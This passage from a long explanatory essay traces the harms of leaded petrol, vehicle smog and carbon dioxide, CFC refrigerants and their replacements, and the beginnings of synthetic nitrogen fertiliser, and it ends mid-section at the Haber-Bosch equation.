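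The companies argued that the men had died from handling the concentrated additive, that better ventilation could prevent such deaths, and that nobody had shown that the diluted fuel was harmful. One executive called the additive an apparent "gift of God" because it would make oil last longer. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, and Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, opposed it. Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

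The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined 252 drivers, garage workers and other men. In January 1926 it reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban. But it had worked for only about seven months, and it warned that wider use over many years might produce a different result. It asked the government to keep studying the question, but most of the research in the next four decades came from a Cincinnati laboratory funded by the lead and car industries. Its director, Robert Kehoe, was also Ethyl's medical adviser. He argued that lead occurs naturally in the body, that people excrete it about as fast as they absorb it, and that a blood level below 80 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL) does no harm. He also held that anyone who objected should first prove the damage.

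The strongest challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist in California who had used lead isotopes to calculate the age of the Earth. That work required him to keep stray lead out of his samples, and he found it everywhere. He then showed that surface seawater contained much more lead than deep water, which suggested that most of it had arrived recently. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as was natural. Kehoe had mistaken the common level for the natural one because he had compared contaminated people with other contaminated people. Ice from Greenland later showed lead rising steeply after 1940. The oil industry stopped funding Patterson's work, and in 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air.

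Patterson was right that the common level of lead in people's blood was far above the natural one. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives an estimated pre-industrial level of 0.016 µg/dL. Between 1976 and 1980, nearly 80% of small children in the United States had more than 10 µg/dL, over 600 times as much.

Officials were slow to lower the blood lead level they considered dangerous. Until 1970 it was 60 µg/dL, close to levels at which children can suffer convulsions or die. They reduced it to 40 in 1971, 30 in 1978, 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991, according to *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children’s Intellectual Function*, an analysis led by the physician Bruce Lanphear that combined data from several countries. Lanphear and his colleagues found lower IQ scores even in children whose blood lead had never reached 7.5 µg/dL, and they found no level below which lead was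 harmless.

### How much harm lead did

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates how much lead Americans alive in 2015 had in their blood as small children. For the years from 1976, it uses blood samples from 11,616 children in a national health survey. No comparable samples exist for 1940 to 1975, so it estimates those levels from leaded petrol sales, based on how closely children's blood lead followed sales between 1976 and 1993. It then uses Lanphear's results to convert blood lead into lost IQ points, and multiplies the loss at each lead level by the number of people at that level.

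They found that more than 170 million people, over half the population, had once had more than 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood. The average loss was 2.6 IQ points. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points on average. Losing a few points makes little difference to most individuals, but some children had much higher exposure than the average. Across a population, even a small drop in IQ also puts many more people below the threshold for intellectual disability.

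The estimate of 170 million has a margin of error of 2.8 million at 80% confidence. That margin covers sampling error, but not any error from assuming that petrol affected blood lead in 1950 as it did around 1980. Petrol was the main source of lead from the 1940s to the late 1980s, but children also took in lead from paint and pipes, so petrol did not cause the whole loss. The published total of 824,097,690 lost IQ points is given with far more precision than the method can support.

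Lead lowers IQ most steeply at low blood levels. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites an estimate that a child loses 7.4 IQ points as blood lead rises from 0 to 10 µg/dL, but only 2.5 more as it rises from 10 to 30. So for decades, most of the damage to intelligence happened at levels officials considered safe.

Removing lead from petrol had quick results. Shanghai began to phase out leaded petrol in 1997. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the share of the city's children with more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood fell from 57.8% in 1997 to 25.7% in 1998 and 5.8% in 2006. Other sources of lead may also have declined, but such a large fall in the first year was probably due to the change in petrol.

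The highest estimate of deaths comes from the economists Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana, who calculated in 2023 that lead exposure had killed about 5.5 million adults through heart disease and strokes in 2019 (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 8.3 million, according to MDedge). Their estimate is more than six times an earlier one (WYSO, 2023), mainly because the earlier one included only deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure, while theirs included deaths it causes in other ways.

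Their result depends heavily on how much they estimate lead raises the risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. At the average blood lead level in poorer countries, they put this risk at about 1.5 times the risk without lead, with an interval from 1.1 to 1.9, as the Center for Global Development explains. If lead multiplies the risk by R, it accounts for (R − 1)/R of these deaths, which is a third at 1.5, 9% at 1.1 and 47% at 1.9. The ratio comes from comparing people with more and less lead in their blood. These people may also differ in income, diet and smoking, and researchers can never be sure they have adjusted for all such differences. MDedge adds that many countries have no blood lead measurements.

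Even if the 5.5 million figure is right, it is not the toll of leaded petrol, which almost every country had stopped selling for cars by 2019. Some lead from petrol remains in soil and in people's bones, but people now also take in lead from other sources, including batteries, paint and household goods.

Most of Africa had stopped using leaded petrol by 2006 and most of Asia and the Pacific by 2007, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) dates the end of sales there to July 2021, after a 19-year campaign, and credits the end of leaded petrol with preventing more than 1.2 million premature deaths. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) gives this as an annual figure for the worldwide phase-out, so Algeria's last stocks account for very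 little of it. Many small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

A better-informed company with the same objective would probably still have caused this harm. General Motors and its partners wanted engines without knock and a product they could patent, and lowering children's IQs cost them no money. When researchers produced better evidence of the harm in the 1960s, the industry fought it.

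The question about a wider objective is harder, because the committee of 1925 existed to protect public health and still allowed the fuel to be sold. Its members looked for signs of poisoning in grown men and did not know that far smaller doses damage children's brains. But they did know that their study was too short to settle the matter. Someone who cared enough about the public could have kept lead off the market until longer studies were complete, and used alcohol in the meantime at some extra cost, so a narrow objective is the best explanation. Ignorance made the harm worse, but much of the ignorance after 1926 resulted from letting the sellers of lead pay for most of the research.

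### Smog and the catalytic converter

Los Angeles had its first severe smog in the summer of 1943. It stung people's eyes, and some suspected a Japanese gas attack. Officials blamed a chemical plant, but the smog continued after the plant changed its operations. Around 1950 the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit mixed petrol vapour with other ingredients of the city's air, exposed the mixture to light, and reproduced the plant damage that local farmers had been reporting. The main irritants were ozone and related compounds, which form in the air rather than coming directly from exhaust pipes.

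An engine burns fuel so hot that some of the nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine to make nitric oxide (NO). Part of this turns into nitrogen dioxide (NO₂), and sunlight then starts a cycle:

NO₂ + sunlight → NO + O

O + O₂ → O₃

O₃ + NO → NO₂ + O₂

The second reaction makes ozone (O₃) and the third destroys it. With nothing else present, the amount of ozone settles at a level roughly proportional to the ratio of NO₂ to NO. Unburnt petrol breaks down in sunlight and produces radicals that turn NO back into NO₂ without using up ozone. This leaves more NO₂ to make ozone and less NO to destroy it, so ozone accumulates. Mountains and a layer of warm air overhead often trap the mixture over Los Angeles.

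Since exhaust supplies both ingredients, the remedy was to clean it before it left the car. The first converters, on most new American cars from 1975, burned up carbon monoxide and leftover fuel. The three-way converter, which became standard there around 1981, deals with nitrogen oxides as well. It is a ceramic honeycomb with a thin coating of platinum, palladium and rhodium. These metals speed up reactions between the gases without being consumed. Carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel combine with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water, while nitric oxide gives up its oxygen and becomes harmless nitrogen:

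2 CO + O₂ → 2 CO₂

2 NO + 2 CO → N₂ + 2 CO₂

One reaction needs oxygen and the other works best without it, so the converter needs the engine to take in almost exactly enough air to burn all the fuel, about 14.7 kilograms for each kilogram of petrol. If there is more air, the carbon monoxide reacts with oxygen instead of with nitric oxide, and if there is less, some carbon monoxide and fuel pass through. A sensor measures the oxygen in the exhaust, and a controller adjusts the fuel many times a minute to keep the mixture close to this ratio.

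Lead ruins the converter by coating the metals so that the gases can't reach them. New cars therefore needed unleaded petrol, and from 1974 the American government made most large filling stations sell it. The stations also had to use narrower nozzles for unleaded petrol, so that drivers could not easily put leaded petrol into the new cars. The United States began reducing lead partly to protect the converters, which were meant to reduce smog, before officials fully accepted how much lead harmed children.

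Emissions per car fell enormously:

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical American car before controls | 10.6 | 84 | 4.1 |
| Limit for new cars, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Limit for new cars, 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

By 2025, American rules limited new cars to an average of 0.03 grams of hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides combined per mile, about one five-hundredth of the original level. Los Angeles has many more cars than in the 1950s, but its worst ozone readings are less than a third as high. The air there still exceeds the federal limit on many days.

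These limits apply to laboratory tests, which are a proxy for clean air. A converter does little until it is hot, so a car pollutes much more in the first minute or two after a cold start. Diesel engines run with too much air for a three-way converter and need other equipment. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect the test and clean their exhaust properly only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

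Refiners also had to replace lead with another additive that prevented knock. Many American refiners chose MTBE, which dissolves easily in water and makes it taste foul even in tiny amounts. It leaked from filling stations into groundwater, and in 1996 Santa Monica had to close wells that supplied about half its drinking water. After several states banned MTBE, refiners turned to ethanol, which Midgley had used in 1921. Nearly all American petrol now contains about 10% ethanol, and producing that ethanol takes more than a third of the country's maize crop, so the old objection about grain was a serious one.

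For smog, the answers to the two test questions depend on the date. An engineer in 1910 could not have prevented it by caring more about the public, because nobody knew how it formed. Knowledge alone would not have helped either, because cleaner exhaust was worth little to the person buying the car. After Haagen-Smit's work, the main obstacle was divided control. A motorist who paid for cleaner exhaust would still have breathed everyone else's, and if only one manufacturer had fitted the equipment, it would have had to charge more than its rivals for something few customers wanted.

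The manufacturers made this worse. In 1969 the government accused the largest of them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting guilt. A year later Congress required cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants, before anyone was sure how to achieve them. Carmakers won several delays, but the law solved the problem that voluntary action could not, because it put the same cost on all of them.

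### Carbon dioxide

Carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel show that combustion has gone wrong. Carbon dioxide shows that it has gone right. If we treat petrol as pure octane, one of its typical ingredients, complete combustion is

2 C₈H₁₈ + 25 O₂ → 16 CO₂ + 18 H₂O

A petrol engine gets its energy by turning fuel into carbon dioxide and water, so no adjustment can keep the energy and avoid the carbon dioxide. The catalytic converter adds slightly to it. A litre of petrol produces about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, more than the petrol itself weighs, because each carbon atom picks up two oxygen atoms from the air. A full 50-litre tank holds about 37 kilograms of petrol, which produces 115 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a car that captured its own carbon dioxide would have to carry about three times the weight of its fuel.

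A more efficient engine burns less fuel per kilometre, but cheaper travel may lead people to drive further. IISD reported in 2021 that transport produced nearly a quarter of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, with a forecast of a third by 2050. In recent years transport has emitted a little over 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly three-quarters of it from road vehicles. Cars and vans alone produce about a tenth of all energy-related carbon dioxide.

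The first motorists could reasonably plead ignorance of this harm, but governments after 1965 had a poor case for doing so. In 1896, when motor cars were still a curiosity, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 5 or 6 °C. He expected this to take a very long time and thought it would make cold countries more pleasant. In 1938 the engineer Guy Callendar argued that warming had begun, but few people believed him, and he too thought it was beneficial. By 1965, however, scientific advisers to the American president were warning that burning fossil fuels might change the climate in harmful ways.

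A motorist who only wanted to get somewhere would have made the same choice even with better information. Caring about side effects as well would not have helped much in 1900. Americans bought 4,192 cars that year, about 1,575 of them electric, but the electric cars had heavy lead batteries and a short range, and most of their electricity came from coal. For most of the twentieth century, no alternative could do everything the petrol car did without adding carbon dioxide to the air.

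This is the closest the chain comes to an unavoidable trade-off, although only the choice between cars was so limited. Governments could have taxed fuel more, favoured smaller cars or spent more on trains and trams, as some did. The trade-off has become much weaker since cheap lithium batteries arrived in the 2010s. The larger obstacle now is divided control, on a bigger scale than with smog. Los Angeles got much cleaner air when American cars became cleaner, but a country that stops burning petrol prevents only a small part of the warming it will suffer.

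### Electric cars

About a quarter of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 were electric, counting plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine. In China the share was more than half. Fully electric cars made up about 96% of sales in Norway, which taxed petrol cars heavily and largely exempted electric ones, but only about 8% in the United States. Cars last for many years, so only about one in twenty cars on the road worldwide was electric by the end of 2025.

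An electric car has no exhaust, but making its battery emits a lot of carbon dioxide, and generating its electricity may too. Suppose that manufacturing an electric car emits 3 tonnes more than manufacturing a petrol car, and that it uses 0.18 kilowatt-hours per kilometre. A comparable petrol car emits about 200 grams per kilometre, including emissions from producing the fuel. With fairly clean electricity, at 200 grams per kilowatt-hour, the electric car emits 36 grams per kilometre. It therefore saves 164 grams per kilometre and makes up for the extra manufacturing emissions after about 18,000 kilometres, which many drivers cover in a year and a half. With electricity almost entirely from coal, at 900 grams per kilowatt-hour, it saves only 38 grams per kilometre and takes about 79,000 kilometres to make up for them.

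In 2025 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that an electric car sold in the European Union that year would have 73% lower lifetime emissions than a petrol car, including emissions from manufacturing. The estimate assumes that European electricity will keep getting cleaner during the car's life. If it gets cleaner more slowly than assumed, the saving will be smaller, but only very dirty electricity would eliminate it.

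Some of the other problems are harder to compare, because they affect different people. Most of the world's cobalt comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where some children mine it by hand in dangerous pits. Nickel mining has destroyed forest in Indonesia, and extracting lithium uses water in some of the driest parts of Chile. Many newer batteries contain no cobalt or nickel, but they still need lithium. Electric cars are also heavier than petrol cars, so their tyres tend to shed more particles, though their brakes shed fewer because the motor does much of the slowing down.

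An electric car contains about 200 kilograms of minerals such as copper, lithium, nickel and graphite, several times as much as a petrol car, and miners dig up many times that weight in rock to get them. But a petrol car that uses 7 litres per 100 kilometres burns about 10 tonnes of fuel over 200,000 kilometres. Unlike the fuel, most of the metal in a battery can be used again if someone collects the battery and has a safe place to take it apart.

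That second condition matters because many countries already recycle nearly all the lead in ordinary car batteries, and doing it badly poisons the neighbourhood. McFarland and colleagues cite a UNICEF estimate that 800 million children are still exposed to high levels of lead, largely because poorer countries do too little to regulate industries such as battery recycling.

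## Refrigerants: toxic gases, the ozone layer and the replacements

In 1928 Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had put lead in petrol, set out to replace the poisonous gas in General Motors' refrigerators, some of which leaked. He chose a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that people could safely breathe and that did not burn. CFCs turned out to destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments have since banned them and the ozone layer is slowly recovering, but the replacement gases have caused other problems.

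### Why early refrigerators killed people

A refrigerator cools food by evaporating a liquid, the refrigerant, in pipes inside the cabinet, which takes heat from the air around them. A compressor then squeezes the vapour. This makes it hotter than the kitchen, so it gives off heat there, turns back into liquid and goes round again. A suitable refrigerant must boil well below the freezing point of water. In the 1920s nearly all the practical ones were poisonous, like sulphur dioxide, flammable, like propane, or both, like ammonia and methyl chloride.

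*Household Refrigeration*, an American handbook of 1927, put the number of refrigerating machines in the country's homes at about 500,000, more than three-quarters of them filled with sulphur dioxide. That gas can badly damage the lungs, but it smells so sharp that people usually leave the room in time. Methyl chloride, another refrigerant, has only a faint smell, so people could breathe it in their sleep. In 1923 a dealer advertised it as "harmless, odorless and non-poisonous", according to Cincinnati Magazine's *Refrigeration Was A Wonderful Invention When It Wasn’t Trying To Kill You*. In 1929 methyl chloride was blamed for a series of deaths in Chicago.

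Doctors had little information about methyl chloride poisoning. Kegel, McNally and Pope (1929) noted in *Methyl Chloride Poisoning from Domestic Refrigerators* that textbooks mentioned the gas briefly or left out its toxicity, because poisoning had been rare. In 1879 a British committee on anaesthetics had found that the gas had only a mild narcotic effect.

The early refrigerants were dangerous enough to make a strong case for a safer one, but some later accounts exaggerate the danger. Invention & Technology's *Freon* (2010) attributes more than 100 deaths at a Cleveland hospital in 1929 to a leak of methyl chloride. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Clinic Disaster*, 123 people died there, probably because a light bulb heated X-ray film, which gave off poisonous fumes.

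### A very stable gas

In *Twice in a Lifetime*, one of his radio talks, Charles Kettering recalled that when he was head of research at General Motors, the company had asked for an inexpensive gas that was not flammable, toxic or irritating. Midgley and the chemist Albert Henne began with the periodic table. Compounds of elements further to the right tended to be less flammable, and compounds of lighter elements tended to be less toxic. Both trends pointed to fluorine. Many fluorine compounds are deadly, but the bond between fluorine and carbon is so strong that the fluorine rarely breaks free.

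They settled on dichlorodifluoromethane (CCl₂F₂), which the company sold as Freon and engineers now call CFC-12. At a chemists' meeting in 1930, Midgley inhaled a lungful of it, then blew out a candle with the breath. Within five years, American manufacturers had sold more than 8 million refrigerators containing Freon. After the Second World War, companies also used CFCs to propel paint and deodorant from spray cans. The cans released far more CFCs than refrigerators did, because refrigerators keep the gas in a closed circuit.

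According to the 1927 handbook, a refrigerant should not burn, harm health or corrode the bearings. It also should not react with air, because a leak might then form acids and disturb the machine. These requirements cover the machine and the people near it, but not what happens to the gas after it escapes. CFC-12 met them very well, but because it reacts with almost nothing, it also stays in the atmosphere for about a hundred years.

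### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone irritates people's eyes and lungs in smog, but most of the world's ozone is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. It forms when ultraviolet light splits ordinary oxygen:

O₂ + ultraviolet light → O + O

Each atom then joins an oxygen molecule to make ozone, just as it does nearer the ground.

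Most pollutants never get that high, because they react with other gases or wash out in the rain. CFCs do neither, so over several years the winds carry them up. There the ultraviolet light is strong enough to break off a chlorine atom:

CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and passes it on to a free oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

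Together these two steps turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so it comes out unchanged and can repeat the process. One atom may destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound such as hydrogen chloride.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, described this process in *Nature* in June 1974. According to *Invention & Technology*, they estimated that losing 5% of the ozone would cause 40,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and that continued use of CFCs could destroy 30 to 50% of the layer. The US National Research Council lowered its estimate of the eventual loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2 and 4% by 1984.

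In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station each October had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had marked them as possible errors, and NASA scientists were still checking them.

The reactions known in 1974 could not explain so large a loss, because there are few free oxygen atoms over Antarctica in early spring. The explanation was the cold. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over Antarctica in winter, and it gets so cold that thin clouds form in the stratosphere. On their surfaces, the less reactive chlorine compounds turn into chlorine gas:

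HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which attack ozone as before. This time the resulting ClO molecules react with each other, so they need no free oxygen:

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

In 1987 researchers flew an aircraft from Chile into the Antarctic ozone hole and found that ozone dropped sharply exactly where chlorine monoxide rose. After that, few scientists doubted that chlorine from CFCs was causing the hole.

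### Could anyone have known in 1930?

Some of the knowledge needed to foresee the damage to the ozone layer existed in Midgley's time. Chemists had found in the laboratory that chlorine breaks down ozone in the light, and in 1930 the mathematician Sydney Chapman published the first good explanation of how the ozone layer forms. But nobody could detect traces of CFCs in the air until James Lovelock invented a sensitive enough instrument in 1957. In the early 1970s he found CFCs all over the Atlantic, at a few dozen parts per trillion, and concluded that they were no conceivable hazard. Since Lovelock saw no danger even after measuring them, we can hardly blame Midgley for missing it four decades earlier.

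A careful person in 1930 could still have asked where such a stable gas would go, and the answer was that it would accumulate in the air. That was a reason to keep checking the air, but not a reason to keep using methyl chloride in kitchen refrigerators.

Preventing the harm therefore required both a wider objective than General Motors had and the knowledge that CFCs would thin the ozone layer. A public health officer in 1930, without that knowledge, would have wanted CFCs even more than the company did. General Motors might have gone ahead even with the knowledge, since a thinner ozone layer would have cost it nothing.

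After 1974 the main obstacle to phasing out CFCs was that no single country controlled their use. A country that gave them up paid the whole cost of doing so but was still exposed to the damage from other countries' emissions. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when cheap alternatives were available, yet world production was growing again within a few years. DuPont, the largest producer, shelved its search for new refrigerants around 1980 because they would have cost more than CFCs and no law required anyone to buy them.

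### The replacements

Chemists have since changed the molecule three times. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain hydrogen, which lets hydroxyl radicals in the lower atmosphere react with them and break down most of the gas before it reaches the stratosphere. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine. Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) are HFCs with a double bond between two carbon atoms. Hydroxyl reacts with this bond so quickly that the most common HFOs last a few weeks at most.

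| Refrigerant | Problem it solved | Problem it left | Ozone depletion | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Poisoning and fire | Ozone loss, strong warming | 1 | 12,500 |
| HCFC-22 | Most of the ozone loss | Some ozone loss, warming | 0.055 | 1,960 |
| HFC-134a | The rest of the ozone loss | Warming | 0 | 1,530 |
| HFO-1234yf | Nearly all the direct warming | A persistent acid, slight flammability | 0 | less than 1 |

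The ozone figures come from the Montreal Protocol and compare each gas with the same mass of CFC-11, another common CFC. The warming figures come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 report and compare each gas with carbon dioxide over a hundred years. Half a kilogram of CFC-12 leaking from a car's air conditioner warms the climate as much as about 6 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The same leak of HFC-134a is equivalent to about three-quarters of a tonne of carbon dioxide, and of HFO-1234yf to less than half a kilogram.

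Most of these problems were foreseeable. Chemists knew by the mid-1970s that CFCs trap heat, so it was no surprise that HFCs do too. Governments accepted HFCs because saving the ozone layer was more urgent. The engineer James Calm argued in *The next generation of refrigerants* (2007) that dealing with environmental problems one at a time causes harm that people almost certainly have to reverse later. He was right about HFCs, although CFCs would have destroyed more ozone if governments had waited for a refrigerant without faults.

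### Trifluoroacetic acid

The persistent acid is trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). Rain carries it into rivers, groundwater and crops, where it hardly breaks down. HFO-1234yf turns almost entirely into TFA, and because the two molecules weigh the same, each kilogram of the refrigerant produces about a kilogram of acid. Lucy Hart and colleagues at Lancaster University estimate that HFC-134a has a yield of only 9%, or about 100 grams of acid per kilogram. HFC-134a still accounted for 69% of the TFA in their model in 2022 because so much of it escapes. If HFO-1234yf replaces it and leaks at the same rate, the new refrigerant will produce about ten times as much TFA but cause almost no warming.

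Some pesticides and medicines also break down into TFA. In 2025 Pesticide Action Network Europe, a campaign group, tested 49 wines and found no TFA in those made before 1988 but an average of about 120 micrograms per litre in recent ones. The sample was small, but the increase is much too large to be sampling error.

Experts disagree about how much this matters. In 2025 the European Chemicals Agency opened a consultation on a German proposal to classify TFA as toxic to reproduction, mainly because unborn rabbits developed malformed eyes after their mothers received high doses. Those who consider TFA safe point out that these doses were thousands of times what people take in. In a 2025 draft, the European Food Safety Authority proposed an acceptable daily intake of 0.03 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person. Someone who drinks two litres of water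 a day with one microgram of TFA per litre gets about a thousandth of that amount from the water.

Germany's guideline for TFA in drinking water is 60 micrograms per litre, but the guideline is 2.2 in the Netherlands, where officials assumed that TFA acts like better-studied PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorine compounds. European Union limits for 20 named PFAS in drinking water took effect in January 2026, but TFA is not among them. Five European countries have proposed restricting PFAS as a group, including many HFCs and HFOs, and the EU was still considering the proposal in 2026.

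On present evidence, the TFA in drinking water is unlikely to be harming people. The better argument for caution is that the amount keeps growing and nobody has a practical way to remove it from the environment. If the safe level turns out to be lower than regulators think, stopping production will not bring the concentration down for a very long time. CFCs were also stable, and people thought they were harmless before discovering the damage they did. Scientists have at least been measuring TFA and testing its toxicity while the amounts are still small.

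### How the repair works

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required them to halve their CFC production and consumption by the end of the century, but the parties soon agreed that rich countries would stop production by 1996. The parties can tighten the schedule for gases the treaty already covers without ratifying a new one, and panels of scientists and engineers report to them at least every four years.

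Other rules dealt with the problem that control was divided among many countries. Members could not trade in CFCs with non-members, so countries that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got extra time, and a Multilateral Fund helps them pay for the change, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains. Every country has now joined.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, even though they do not harm ozone. Rich countries must cut them 85% by 2036. China and most other developing countries must cut them 10% by 2029, 30% by 2035 and 80% by 2045. India and some other hot countries do not have to freeze their use until 2028. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will prevent 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

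### How well it has worked

The World Meteorological Organization and UN Environment Programme's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries keep to current policies. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. In 2025 the hole was the fifth smallest since 1992. In 2026, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, it was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometres at its height. The polar vortex was unusually strong that year, which kept the air cold for longer. Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research for many years, estimates in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a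 decade* (2026) that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. The concentration of these gases over Antarctica is better evidence of recovery. According to the figures in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, it has fallen about a third of the way from its peak to the level before the hole appeared.

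The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, including some HFOs, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that production would fall. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) show that both assumptions were wrong. IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* puts their projected leak rate at 3.6%, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years. The treaty doesn't directly limit leaks from equipment already in use either. According to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), the gases that companies will put into new products by 2050 could warm the climate as much as 61 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would, though better maintenance and recycling would keep much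 of the gas out of the air.

Estimates of the harm avoided are very large. Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting gases kept growing by 3% a year, and two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. In Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), the atmospheric scientist Laura Revell says that nearly all of it would have been gone by the middle of the century. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. These calculations assume that without the treaty nobody would have done much about CFCs, even as the damage became obvious. Some countries would surely have acted on their own, so the treaty's real benefit is probably smaller than estimated, but the estimates would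 have to be far too high for it to be small.

### Why it was possible

Only a couple of dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments could regulate them without changing the habits of refrigerator owners. The producers also expected to sell the substitutes. DuPont publicly backed international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. In *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026), Stefan Reimann attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to close cooperation between science, politics and industry. That is fair, though industry cooperated much more readily once it had substitutes to sell.

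It also helped that scientists could measure the cause directly. CFCs have no significant natural source, so any found in the air must have been manufactured. In 2018 researchers reported that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling more slowly than expected. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the excess to eastern China, where some companies were making CFC-11 illegally. Emissions fell again after the authorities acted.

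Carbon dioxide is a harder problem in all these respects. Almost everyone burns fuel, and nature also emits carbon dioxide. An engine can't run on petrol without producing the gas, whereas a refrigerator works best when it loses no refrigerant.

The harm to the ozone layer and the climate did shrink from one problem to the next. HFC emissions in 2020 had the same warming effect as roughly 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The figure for ozone-depleting gases was about 9 billion tonnes at their peak in the late 1980s, even though the world had far fewer refrigerators and air conditioners then. TFA is harder to compare, because nobody yet knows how much harm it will do.

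Household refrigerators can avoid TFA by using isobutane, as most new ones do. Isobutane was already on the handbook's list of refrigerants in 1927. It doesn't harm the ozone layer and has very little effect on the climate. It is flammable, but a modern refrigerator is tightly sealed and needs only a few tens of grams.

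## Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser

Crops need nitrogen to make protein, and nothing can replace it the way other gases replaced CFCs in refrigerators. Just before the First World War, chemists learned to make nitrogen fertiliser from air, and this fertiliser now helps feed nearly half of humanity. But at least half of the nitrogen farmers apply escapes from their fields, polluting water and air and warming the climate.

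### The wheat problem

In his 1898 *Address of the President before the British Association*, the British chemist William Crookes warned that the world would soon run short of wheat. By his count, 516.5 million people ate bread, and their number was growing by more than 6 million a year. Farmers could add at most about 100 million acres of wheat, enough to meet demand until 1931. After that they would have to grow more on each acre, which would take more nitrogen.

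Air is 78% nitrogen, but most plants can use nitrogen only after it has been "fixed", or combined with other elements. Bacteria do this slowly in the soil and on the roots of clover and beans. In 1898 the largest other source was sodium nitrate from the Chilean desert. On a test field at Rothamsted in England, wheat averaged 11.9 bushels an acre a year over 13 years without manure, and 36.4 bushels over the next 13 years with nitrate and other minerals. Crookes calculated that raising the world's average yield from 12.7 to 20 bushels would take 12 million tons of nitrate a year. That was ten times what Chile exported and would have exhausted its deposits in about four years. He proposed fixing nitrogen from the air with an electric flame instead.

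He then asked whether this was "simply shifting difficulties a little further back", but he considered only supplies, and was satisfied once he had calculated that Niagara Falls could provide enough electricity. He did not ask what so much nitrate would do after rain washed it off the fields. In the same speech he complained that British towns flushed nitrogen into the sea, but only because the nitrogen was worth £16 million a year as manure.

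In 1931, by which time Crookes had expected a shortage, wheat was so plentiful that its price had collapsed, because farmers had ploughed far more land than he thought possible. The world came to depend on synthetic fertiliser mainly after the Second World War, when the population grew much faster.

### The Haber-Bosch process

The method that succeeded was not Crookes's flame. The German chemist Fritz Haber combined nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia:

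N₂ + 3 H₂ ⇌ 2 NH₃

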